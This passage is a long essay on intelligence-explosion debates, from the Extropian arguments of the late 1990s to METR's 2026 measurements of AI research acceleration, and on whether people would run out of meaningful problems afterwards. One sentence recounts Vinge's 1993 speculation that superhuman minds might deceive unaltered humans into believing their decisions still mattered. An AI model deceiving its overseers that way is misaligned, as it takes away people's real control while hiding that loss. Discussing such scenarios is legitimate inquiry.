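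Against the first, More argued that a machine with a human-level mind running at enormous speed would still have a human's limited imagination. It would also have to conduct experiments, wait for the results and get the cooperation of slower minds. The waiting alone can severely limit progress. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a research project and experiments the other 10, even infinitely fast thought makes the project only ten times faster. That is much less than a million times, though it still cuts a ten-year project to one year.

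More also asked why human-level machines should find a way to make anyone drastically smarter when cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not. A single AI might think faster than a single scientist, but a community of scientists can divide up the work. This comparison leaves out how easily people can copy software. Producing a human researcher takes more than twenty years, but the owner of one good artificial researcher could run thousands of copies on the day it was finished. More considered a world with millions of very fast minds working together and conceded that it would see "some impressively swift improvements", denying only that these would amount to a break in history.

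More's case against the second assumption was stronger. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money and would have to work with people, companies and other machines, so the "speed and viscosity of the rest of the world" would hold it back, he wrote. Businesses had used computers for decades but had begun to show clear gains in productivity only in the last few years, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. One superintelligence, or a few, would speed up the economy only slightly. A larger number would speed it up more, especially if they arose from a closer union of people and machines, which he thought was the most likely route. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he concluded, meaning strong but continuous acceleration.

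Max More allowed for one exception, in which advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. He also wrote that enormous improvements in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries". A Surge could therefore be slow enough for three generations to adapt to it, or fast enough to end within one government's term. Either would be continuous, but people could take a full part only in the slower one.

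The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that most of humanity would not take part, however fast or slow the change. He pointed out that adding a small resistance term to the right equation makes runaway growth finite, and that such resistance is always present in the world. If a few people did advance beyond everyone else's view, they would still need power supplies and protection from an envious majority. On this view, the people left behind would have no part in the discoveries but would keep some control over those who made them.

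### Higher output and faster growth

Hanson asked what an increase in intelligence would do to economic growth. In his symposium comment, he imagined an engineer who makes itself 1 per cent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do the same again sooner. This leads to an explosion if the task stays equally hard, but in most fields the easy gains come first. Schools begin with the most valuable ideas, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen steadily for most of the century without speeding up. Computers had made engineers far more capable, yet the number of components on a chip had kept doubling at the same pace, a pattern known as Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder.

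He also distinguished a one-time increase in output from a higher rate of growth. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3 per cent annually, and new software gives everyone a one-time productivity gain of 10 per cent. Output rises to 110 and keeps growing by 3 per cent. After twenty years it is 199 instead of 181, still 10 per cent ahead. If the software had instead raised the growth rate to 4 per cent, output would have reached 219 and the lead would still be widening. An explosion requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, so a single gain in intelligence, however large, is not enough.

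On 7 September 1998, Hanson called timing "the central issue". He thought most people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman minds and a barely imaginable world within a billion years. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the transformed world a few years later. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as processors do. He pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become much faster over the past century without much effect on the pace of progress.

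Hal Finney suggested that computers might have little effect until their total power was comparable to that of human brains. This answers the second fact well. If machines do a thousandth of the world's thinking, doubling their power adds only a tenth of one per cent to the total. After ten doublings they do about half of the thinking, and the next doubling increases the total by half. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But an economy that doubled every two years would be more than five times as large after a parliament's five-year term. People could therefore have great difficulty keeping up even if Vinge greatly overestimated the speed.

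### Where a self-improving machine might stop

Yudkowsky thought More's first doubt was the best objection anyone had raised, because facts about the mind and AI could settle it. In reply, he described how three properties of a seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design, affect one another. *Power* is the raw computing power it can use. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence it gets out of that power. *Intelligence* determines how well it can rewrite its own code, and better code makes it more efficient, so each gain in intelligence can lead to another.

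How far this goes depends on the size of the gains. Suppose every gain of one unit leads to a further gain of *k* units. If *k* is one half, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the AI levels off two units above its starting point. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains never get smaller, and the AI has passed what he called the Transcend Point. This series adds up gains in ability, while the one in "Staring" adds up years. An AI could pass the Transcend Point and still take a century over each step, so a rapid explosion also requires the steps to be short.

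Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, because an AI that doesn't understand its own overall design can make its routines run faster but cannot invent new abilities. He cited EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could not write itself new areas of skill. He argued that an AI that got past this point and reached human level would already be well beyond human, because it would combine a person's judgement with a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the computer Deep Blue inside his head. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have the results of examining a million moves.

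Yudkowsky then gave an argument for More's view. All human beings operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or could mark a point at which every mind gets stuck. "Max More, as I said, could be right," he wrote. But people cannot rewire their own brains, so their limits are weak evidence about a machine that can rewrite its own program. On balance, he expected an AI to get stuck somewhere below human level and then improve suddenly, passing people quickly. If power, efficiency and intelligence happened to balance in just the wrong way, it might stay at human level for years, but he guessed, without giving a calculation, that ten was the upper limit. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete", but the distinction between gains that shrink and gains that sustain themselves is still central to the subject.

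Yudkowsky said much less in reply to More's second doubt. He expected the snap to end at a level of intelligence high enough to build "rapid infrastructure", chiefly nanotechnology, and More had already made an exception for a world with nanotechnology. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether a very fast mind could soon gain the means to act on the physical world as quickly as it thought. Yudkowsky still allowed that society might matter. On 11 September he listed six subjects that a rational debate about the Singularity would have to draw on, and the last was how human society itself might change course.

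Vinge's bets of September 1998 allowed for both outcomes, since one of the two possibilities he tied for third place, a gentle merging of people and machines, is close to More's Surge. He said someone at an AI conference in 1982 had told him this gentle version happened centuries ago, so the change can evidently be gradual enough that people disagree about whether they have been through it. The other possibility in third place, human beings with amplified intelligence, worried him more than its ranking suggests. He agreed that it might develop slowly, but thought it could then become explosive. He also thought it might come out of research that did not seem relevant to the public, so people who rely on a slow start to warn them may not notice it.

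### Bonds and chips in the debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the same question again in 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that had found tools able to improve one another and was seeking venture capital. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement do occur but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

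Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, agreed that most feedback is weak, and explained why with an example. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond for $10,000 and spends the $500 it pays him each year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead keeps reinvesting the payments, his wealth grows exponentially. The first case is Hanson's one-time gain, and Yudkowsky thought most uses of computers in research were like it. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they couldn't copy the design, they would double the power of their chips in about seventeen months instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that computers already mattered far more to chip design than his guess implied, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had never worked at Intel.

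The result is very different if the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. Chips 64 times faster then make the whole research effort 64 times faster at once. Let *y* be the total time the engineers have experienced and *t* the time on the calendar, in suitable units. If chip speed grows exponentially with the engineers' experience, then:

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

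where *C* is a constant. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* grows without limit. This is the old doubling series in continuous form, and Yudkowsky stressed that it was not a realistic forecast. He also thought it missed the interesting part of the problem, because it made minds faster without making them any cleverer.

In the model, faster thinking shortens a bottleneck. Suppose that engineers would normally be stuck for ten years before their next breakthrough. If they run 64 times faster than a human brain, those ten years take only 57 calendar days. This works for any delay that consists of thinking. To extend it to physical delays, Yudkowsky had to assume that the engineers' robots and sensors would speed up along with their minds, which More had doubted.

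Hanson answered that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest economic models of growth include. He added that a loop in which each factor encourages the next does not necessarily accelerate. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that self-improvement can get stuck "for a billion years" if its returns are flat or limited. By then both agreed that such a loop could either explode or die out, but neither had data to show which would happen with AI.

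### Forethought's measurements

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, looked for such data. It considers a scenario in which AI systems do all the work of AI research while the amount of computer hardware stays the same. Progress would then come only from better software, so factories would hardly matter.

The report illustrates the idea with an artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and progress becomes infinite after eight months. These are the figures in the second row of the table above, with months in place of years. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as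 the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

To compare this with real research, Eth and Davidson used a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. An *r* of 1 corresponds to a *c* of 2, the dividing line between slowdown and acceleration, and higher values mean acceleration. Their best evidence came from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI had estimated *r* at 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the central estimate was 0.8. This evidence makes an explosion somewhat more likely than not, but the range also includes a slowdown.

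However, progress could be very fast at first even if it is slowing down. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software is about thirty times better after ten months. For people trying to keep up, the length of the first few doublings may matter more than whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

The report discusses two main obstacles to an explosion. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run, and training each new generation of AI takes months. Eth and Davidson thought more efficient software might shorten both the experiments and the training, so neither obstacle would necessarily stop one. In a 2026 paper, the group was more doubtful about training time. They expected it to reach some minimum, after which progress could still be faster than exponential but would not head towards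 infinity.

Eth and Davidson also allowed for people to intervene. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed lockdowns when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell. The public might similarly demand restrictions on AI when progress seemed too fast and want them lifted when it seemed too slow, which could hold the pace fairly steady. But governments can impose a lockdown within days of a rise in cases because health services count cases daily, whereas the public cannot react to progress inside a company's laboratory until somebody tells them about it.

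### The pace of AI research in November 2026

By late 2026, researchers could measure part of the feedback loop directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In METR's original measurements, this length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

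The gains continued on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems. Models did worse where success depended on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this weakness could slow the loop.

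Progress can be rapid without AI causing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was the cause at one leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But it said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take a large part of the case on trust.

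If the finding is right, it weakens one of Hanson's arguments. He observed in 1998 that better tools made engineers more capable without making progress faster, but at Anthropic better tools seem to have roughly doubled the pace. The finding also counts against More's suggestion that machines would be no better than human scientists at improving machine intelligence. It does not show that the pace will keep rising, as an explosion requires.

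In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that the assessment had strongly convinced him that AI would take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but had only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an explosion would follow. A twofold increase achieved mainly through extra artificial labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments stops such gains from the start. The shortage could still take effect later, which Davidson had always considered the most plausible form of the objection.

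More's first doubt also appears in a newer form in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), which argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. METR's results show why this might be a problem. Developers can train a model intensively on anything a program can grade, such as code, but they have no comparable way to train it to choose a promising line of research or judge a philosophical argument. Self-improving machines might then get better very quickly at whatever developers can score and much more slowly at everything else.

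### Fast laboratories in a slow society

All of these measurements tracked progress in AI itself, and hospitals, courts and farms may change at a different speed. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They share More's second doubt without relying on his first, since they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

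More returned to the subject in June 2025 with an essay called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". He again predicted a surge and described what would slow it down, including old equipment, conflicting national regulations and people's distrust of new technology. One of his examples was software that works only if sales staff share their leads, which they are reluctant to do. In a second essay that August, "The Non-Singular Singularity", he asked whether people should expect an intelligence explosion once machines reach human level, and whether they could avoid one while keeping the acceleration. In 1998 he had mainly argued that a sudden break was unlikely, but now he was also asking how to prevent it.

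A reader of the second essay doubted that change was accelerating at all. American productivity had risen by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1 per cent a year) but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7 per cent a year). A reply, apparently from More, agreed that there was no trend towards faster economic growth, but pointed out that many believers in the Singularity expect a sudden break in the trend. Past figures can neither refute nor support a forecast of that kind.

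Economic statistics may also miss the changes that matter most. Damien Sullivan suggested in 1998 that human minds might one day dissolve into a shared pool of thinking abilities while economists recorded only a modest rise in national income. Finney saw a different danger. If laboratories produced new ideas much faster than society could absorb them, he thought, some people would push ahead while others held back. He compared the result to the strain in a material whose layers slide past each other, which often ends in a sudden break. Hanson replied that growth had long been like this, since people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, which is true, although most of the unused ideas were harmless.

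More's brakes work best on things that need other people's consent. A new drug needs a regulator to approve it, doctors to prescribe it and patients to take it, and any of them can refuse or delay it. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers needs no such consent, but the hospital's defence depends on managers who approve budgets and technicians who install updates. Slow adoption may therefore delay welcome uses of AI more than feared ones. It also gives the public no say inside the laboratories, where a few companies decide which systems to build next.

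Some researchers have concluded that society needs to deliberately slow down the AI laboratories. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal published in July by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 warning about where AI development could lead. The group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes. More's brakes are existing habits and institutions that slow change whether or not anyone intends them to. A delay until 2040, by contrast, would require governments and companies to agree on it and enforce it while people still do enough of the research to control its pace.

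## Whether the problems would run out

Even if machines changed the world slowly enough for people to keep up, people might one day find nothing left to work on. In 1998 Vinge recalled an idea that he, or perhaps one of his characters, had once put forward. After the Singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state, as long as success was objectively measurable. This led to the question, "So, what do you do after that, Human?"

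A cure for malaria is a goal of this kind, and so is a holiday on one of Saturn's moons. A happy marriage or a just constitution is not, because people have no agreed way to measure either. The idea also applies to only one goal at a time. Two sisters may each want to be the sole owner of their grandmother's ring, and a machine could satisfy only one of them.

Someone who fears that problems will run out may have any of three situations in mind. A woman who loves crosswords might meet them all:

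- *No problems remain.* She has finished every crossword there is, and nobody can make another.
- *Problems remain, but none is interesting.* New crosswords arrive every morning, but she has done so many that she sees through every clue at once.
- *Problems remain, but none needs a human.* Excellent new crosswords arrive every morning, and a computer fills them in before she can find a pencil.

A crossword solver can cover up the computer's answers, but that would not make an easy crossword interesting. A doctor could not reasonably cover up a computer's correct diagnosis for the pleasure of working it out, because the patient wants treatment.

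### Stent's golden age

Progress might also end without any superhuman minds. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted this in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). As Kirkus Reviews summarised the book, Stent thought that progress in the West had depended on people who enjoyed conquering a hostile nature and who brought up their children to work hard. Their accelerating success removed the hardship that had produced such people. Children who grow up in comfort have less reason to struggle, so progress eventually stops itself. Stent, who called his last chapter "The Road to Polynesia", thought with regret that people would come to live like the hippies near his laboratory in Berkeley.

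In Stent's golden age, plenty of problems remain, but people no longer care enough to solve them. Von Neumann had voiced a similar worry to Ulam, that curiosity about science might cease. Later events weakened Stent's evidence. In 1975 hobbyists began meeting a short drive from Berkeley to build their own computers, and some of them came from the counterculture he expected to end progress. A year later, a biochemist and an investor founded Genentech, which helped turn Stent's own field into an industry. Comfort may well make many people less ambitious, but a few ambitious ones can keep progress going.

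Vinge compared his own forecast with Stent's in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, his best case had a stable population of around 3 billion, better educated and more tolerant than people are now. He wanted research into keeping old people young, because people who expected to live for centuries would have a personal stake in problems that far ahead. People in this future have work to do, although machines never surpass them.

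In 1993, Vinge hoped that a Singularity, if one happened, would bring "a golden age that also involved progress". He suggested that the new minds might even give people who stayed as they were "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". These people would go on making decisions, but they would feel useful only because the new minds deceived them into believing that the decisions mattered.

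### Problems beyond any machine

Nielsen gave Vinge reasons to doubt that people would ever attain every measurable goal. Some problems have no general method of solution. For example, no algorithm can always determine whether two descriptions are of the same topological space, which is roughly a shape that can be stretched but not torn. A faster computer would not help, because there is no such algorithm for it to run.

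Other problems have a method, but it takes too long. Suppose that a task of size *n* needs 2ⁿ steps, so that adding 1 to *n* doubles the work. A million is about 2²⁰, so a machine that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more in *n* in the same time:

| *n* | At a billion steps a second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 20 hours | 0.07 seconds |
| 66 | 2,300 years | 20 hours |
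| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. A task that takes 2ⁿ steps would need more than that when *n* is 400.

Nielsen's own example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns one or two bits into a single bit. Anyone who has the wiring diagram and the inputs can work out the final output gate by gate. In the succinct version, the solver gets only a short program that describes the wiring of any gate on request. If each gate is labeled with a binary number a hundred digits long, a one-page program can describe a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates.

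According to Nielsen, computer scientists had proved that neither a classical nor a quantum computer can solve Succinct Circuit Value efficiently. He was right about classical computers, because the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, and a standard theorem shows that some of those problems have no efficient solution. But he claimed too much about quantum computers. A classical computer can simulate an efficient quantum one without using much memory, though it may take a very long time, so a proof that some exponential-time problems need a lot of memory would also prove Nielsen's claim. Nobody had found such a proof in 1998. Most experts expect, reasonably but without proof, that quantum computers can't solve the problem efficiently either.

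Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Problems will therefore not run out altogether. This does little to help people who want something to work on, because no human could solve a problem that no possible machine can solve. Many hard problems have partial solutions, though. A company that cannot find the shortest route through a million towns can always look for a shorter one than it has. People could join that search after a Singularity, but machines would presumably find the improvements first.

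### Boredom and the supply of novelty

The problems might never run out but still be dull. Vinge mentioned in 1993 that comic-book writers were already worrying about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

Members of the Extropians list took up boredom in February 1997, after Bostrom passed on a joke about Anders Sandberg, who considered complex and diverse systems a fundamental good. The philosopher David Pearce had suggested that Sandberg's dopamine system was so active that he hardly ever suffered, and that because boredom was the closest he came, he took it for evil and its opposite for the supreme good. "Touché!" Sandberg answered on 4 February. He agreed that he considered boredom one of the greatest evils in the universe and said this was one reason he had become a transhumanist.

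That evening Mitchell Porter (1997), in *Boredom*, wondered whether boredom would be the main obstacle to living for ever. He imagined someone with a complete theory of physics and the final answers to Yudkowsky's hardest questions: why anything exists, what consciousness is, and what perfect ethics would be. He asked whether this person would be doomed to boredom unless a "translobotomy" restored their earlier uncertainty. Porter saw two possible ways out. A final theory might be only a starting point, as the axioms of set theory are for mathematicians, or people bored with the universe they found could design new things.

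Sandberg developed both ideas the next day. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Everybody on the list knew these rules, yet people kept finding surprising patterns, including one that generates the prime numbers. Sandberg could have made the stronger point that people can build a universal computer out of Life's cells, so no general method can tell whether any given pattern will eventually die out. Someone who knows all the rules of a universe may therefore still have unlimited questions about it. Sandberg was even more interested in creating new worlds, and asked how simple a universe could be and still produce things as complex as ours does.

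Yudkowsky turned the discussion to whether life had any objective meaning. He thought future minds would have to construct one, since he saw none to discover. He put their chance of success at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on how optimistic he felt that day. This worry is separate from boredom, because someone can enjoy collecting stamps while suspecting it is pointless, or be bored as a night watchman while sure the job is worthwhile.

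Porter returned to the subject in October with a better argument against Sandberg's optimism. Numbers and facts about them never run out, but perhaps only finitely many of those facts are interesting. Or the interesting facts might be endless but become harder to find, until the rare surprises no longer made up for "the eons of boring labour".

Bostrom (1997), in *Infinite boredom?*, replied that whether a fact is interesting depends on who is considering it. Humans find certain things interesting because that helped their ancestors survive on the African savanna. He saw no reason for a mind that could redesign itself to keep these interests, and thought it could even decide to find every idea fascinating. He expected future beings to set their curiosity at whatever level best served their other goals, and to produce pleasure directly if they wanted it.

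Mark Crosby objected, in a message that Bostrom quoted, that highly intelligent people who find nothing interesting are not *effectively* intelligent. His point also applies to people who find everything equally interesting, because their curiosity can't help them decide what to think about next. A mathematician who found every sum as exciting as the Riemann hypothesis would have no reason to work on the hypothesis instead of doing sums. Sandberg had already written that boredom keeps a mind from getting stuck in a loop. As a superintelligence, he would want to adjust boredom separately in different parts of his mind, so that one part could happily catalogue the stars while another looked for something better to do. A mind that could adjust its own interest would never have to feel bored, but to use that ability wisely, it would still need something worth being interested in.

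In his 1998 comment, Damien Broderick described people he had met who thought that endless life would be worse than dull, because life would lose its sweetness without the threat of death. He asked whether people can enjoy good health only because somebody else might die of cancer, and called the belief a "doctrine of cowed consolation", fit for prisoners who have given up hope of escape. He admitted that some people would certainly waste endless time and others would find it unbearable. But he argued that people narrow their ambitions because they live less than a century, spending a quarter of it learning the basics and perhaps another quarter in poor health. Anyone can take up the violin or a new language in middle age, but few do, and friends tend to laugh at those who try.

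Broderick expected science to be one of the great diversions of this long future, even for people who were only informed spectators. He was evidently content with a world in which interesting problems remained but his help was not needed to solve them. Vinge agreed with Broderick's defence of long life up to a point. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but thought that to live for a million he would have to become "something greater".

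In May 2002 Eugen Leitl imagined an even later stage in a message to the list. Living things or machines would already be using every atom and all the available energy in the solar system, and any further advances in physics would be out of reach. "What else do you do?" he asked. Robert Bradbury suggested that scientists could explore the possible arrangements of atoms, and that artists could invent new art until it stopped being interesting. After that, he thought, "you hit the suspend button until your protons decay". Earlier that day Bradbury had cited Eric Drexler's estimate that 10¹⁴⁸ patterns of atoms could fill a cubic nanometre. If every one of the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe were a computer checking a million billion patterns a second, they would need about 3 × 10⁴⁵ years to check them all.

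### Singularity Fun Theory

Eleven minutes later Yudkowsky gave a shorter answer, "You have fun", and linked to his essay from that January, *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002). In it he tried to show that at least one kind of fun could last for ever without cheating. He counted it as cheating to switch on the brain's pleasure centre directly, or to remove one's capacity for boredom. He mentioned Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character alters himself to enjoy carving table legs.

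Yudkowsky borrowed the word "sphexish" from Douglas Hofstadter to describe boring activity. It means blindly repetitive, like the behaviour of the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual account, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she may repeat this dozens of times. Yudkowsky wanted a kind of fun that would not be sphexish even to a mind far more intelligent than ours.

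Yudkowsky first considered whether a mind that could observe all its own workings might find the mechanical steps beneath its thoughts tedious. He imagined a woman named Carol who carries out the steps of a program that amounts to a superintelligence having fun. Carol would soon be bored, as Sullivan would have been if he had emulated a Power with pencil and paper. But she would be bored because the repetitive steps took up all her attention and she could not see what they added up to. People don't get bored with the work of their own visual cortex. A mind that could redesign itself could choose not to be bored by its own routine processes, and Yudkowsky did not think this was cheating.

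He proposed that solving a complex new problem is fun, particularly if it breaks down into smaller problems, and those into smaller ones still. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can have a lot of fun working out how to solve it. Solving another scrambled cube by the same method may be relaxing, but it is less fun. To recover the original pleasure, the solver has to invent a new game, such as looking at a cube that somebody has turned only a few times and trying to reverse exactly those turns.

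A more intelligent mind generalises better, so it would tire of Rubik's Cube sooner. A person who has mastered the ordinary cube may see a four-dimensional version as a new problem, while a transhuman would say, "Boring, I already solved this." Smarter minds therefore need harder problems, but Yudkowsky thought they would also find more of them. Humans lose interest in puzzles that could occupy an ape for years, but they have many interests that no ape could share. He inferred that each steady increase in intelligence multiplies the number of enjoyable problems, though he admitted he could not yet state this mathematically.

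He pointed out that the number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions. That is correct, since there are 1,024 strings of ten bits and over a million of twenty. But this number is a poor measure of novelty. His own example, the Rubik's Cube, has about 43 quintillion positions, and a person who knows one general method for solving it finds them all much the same. Most of Bradbury's 10¹⁴⁸ patterns of atoms might be equally monotonous. The comparison with apes is better evidence, but it covers only one increase in intelligence, and nobody knows whether the hundredth would bring as many new pleasures.

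Yudkowsky doubted that abstract puzzles alone would keep anyone going for a million years. Human pleasures come from drives that evolution shaped, such as hunger, and even the number of possible meals is limited. He therefore proposed attaching equally rich emotions to new problems. A well-designed mind would enjoy solving each part of a problem as well as the whole, just as people enjoy each mouthful of a dinner as well as feeling full.

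Yudkowsky found love and altruism harder to preserve, because people in a safe world might never be able to save anyone's life. They could still help a loved one conquer a kingdom in the online game EverQuest, but this would be a real kindness only if the loved one badly wanted the kingdom and would be unhappy without it. He was not sure that a good future should include even that much unhappiness.

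### People who stay as they are

The essay is about minds that keep growing and have adjusted their emotions. Yudkowsky wrote that emotional health after the Singularity would require some adjustment, so by his own account he had not shown that people who refused it would enjoy themselves. He also called the discussion "rather shaky" because it assumed that future minds would keep part of the human design indefinitely.

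A person whose brain never grows cannot, strictly speaking, have infinite fun. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the figure Yudkowsky had used against Sullivan, can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. If each synapse had two settings, the number of combinations would have about thirty trillion digits. Someone with such a brain who lived forever would eventually have to repeat an experience, but this limit is too remote to matter in a life of a million years.

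If boredom came at all, it would come much sooner, once a person had run out of kinds of problems that felt new. If she spent five years on each serious interest, she would need two hundred interests to fill a thousand years and two hundred thousand to fill a million. Two hundred is plausible, since there are about seven thousand living languages alone. But by the fiftieth language, she might feel that she had already solved the problem of learning one, as the cube-solver feels about another scrambled cube.

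Forgetting would make old problems interesting again, just as people enjoy rereading detective stories once they no longer remember the culprit. New generations would help even more, since a Rubik's Cube is new to every child who first picks one up. A population with ordinary lifespans is therefore unlikely to run out of interesting problems, even if people who live for ever might. However, Fun Theory gives an unaltered person no reason to struggle with a problem that a machine has already solved.

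### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom returned to this difficulty in *Deep Utopia* (2024), more than a quarter of a century after the thread on boredom. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. They then live in what he calls a "solved world", where no practical purpose requires human effort.

Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work. A retired accountant can still jog to keep fit and study French to speak it, and Bostrom thinks schools and customs could prepare people to enjoy such a life. In *deep redundancy*, tiny machines could condition her muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit the French directly into her brain. She could still jog and study, but she would no longer need to do either to be fit or speak French.

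In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander arranges Bostrom's answers by what a person is willing to accept as a good life. Someone with no objection to artificial feelings could have permanent bliss and even a permanent sense of meaning. Someone who wanted to enjoy things outside their own head could appreciate art with a greatly improved mind, or just drink tea. Bostrom suggests that Shakespeare might stop being interesting after a few decades, but that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. If he is right, Yudkowsky overstated the importance of novelty, because some pleasures, such as drinking when thirsty, renew themselves each time the need returns.

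People who want to make a difference to somebody are harder to satisfy. Bostrom imagines one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber can then save somebody from sadness, and the person who made the promise has given the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and it is hard to disagree, since the first person could avoid the sadness by not making the promise. For people who want a purpose that nobody has invented for them, Bostrom suggests religious ritual or carrying out the wishes of the dead. For example, a grandmother may have wanted her own descendants to remember her, which a machine cannot do for them.

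Bostrom also disputes whether a meaningful life has to be useful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that such a life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Hammerton reports Bostrom's reply that even people whose efforts achieve nothing could love and appreciate the good things around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than we do. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Ordinary judgements are not much help here, because most people would think less of a father who loved his children but never did anything for them, but they are thinking of children who need things done for them.

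### Chosen difficulty

The idea that chosen difficulty could replace necessary difficulty is older than Bostrom's book. Bernard Suits developed it in his 1978 philosophical dialogue, *The Grasshopper*. In *Defending Games*, C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher who builds on this work, sums up Suits's account of games as "the voluntary attempt to overcome obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but may not carry it there by hand, and a mountaineer may not take a helicopter to the summit. They accept these rules because without them there would be no golf or mountaineering. Suits imagined a utopia in which people already had everything they needed. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), every obstacle there would be artificial, so everything people did would be a game. The drawback, according to the same blog, is that nothing of value would depend on whether anyone won.

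Chess provides some evidence that people can be content with this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human player, yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. The Go champion Lee Sedol reacted differently. He retired three years after losing to the program AlphaGo in 2016, explaining that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Chess players who enjoy the struggle lost little when machines overtook them, but Lee had wanted to be the best, and no choice of rules could make that possible again. Mathematicians who hope to be first to prove a famous theorem are now in much the same position.

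Alexander doubts that even sport would survive a complete understanding of the human body. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, the winner would just be whoever missed the fewest sessions. If athletes could buy new bodies, the richest would win. This is a serious objection to professional contests, but an amateur could still decline to look at the prediction, as the crossword lover covers up the computer's answers. She would have to accept not knowing how much she will lift, as well as the difficulty of lifting it.

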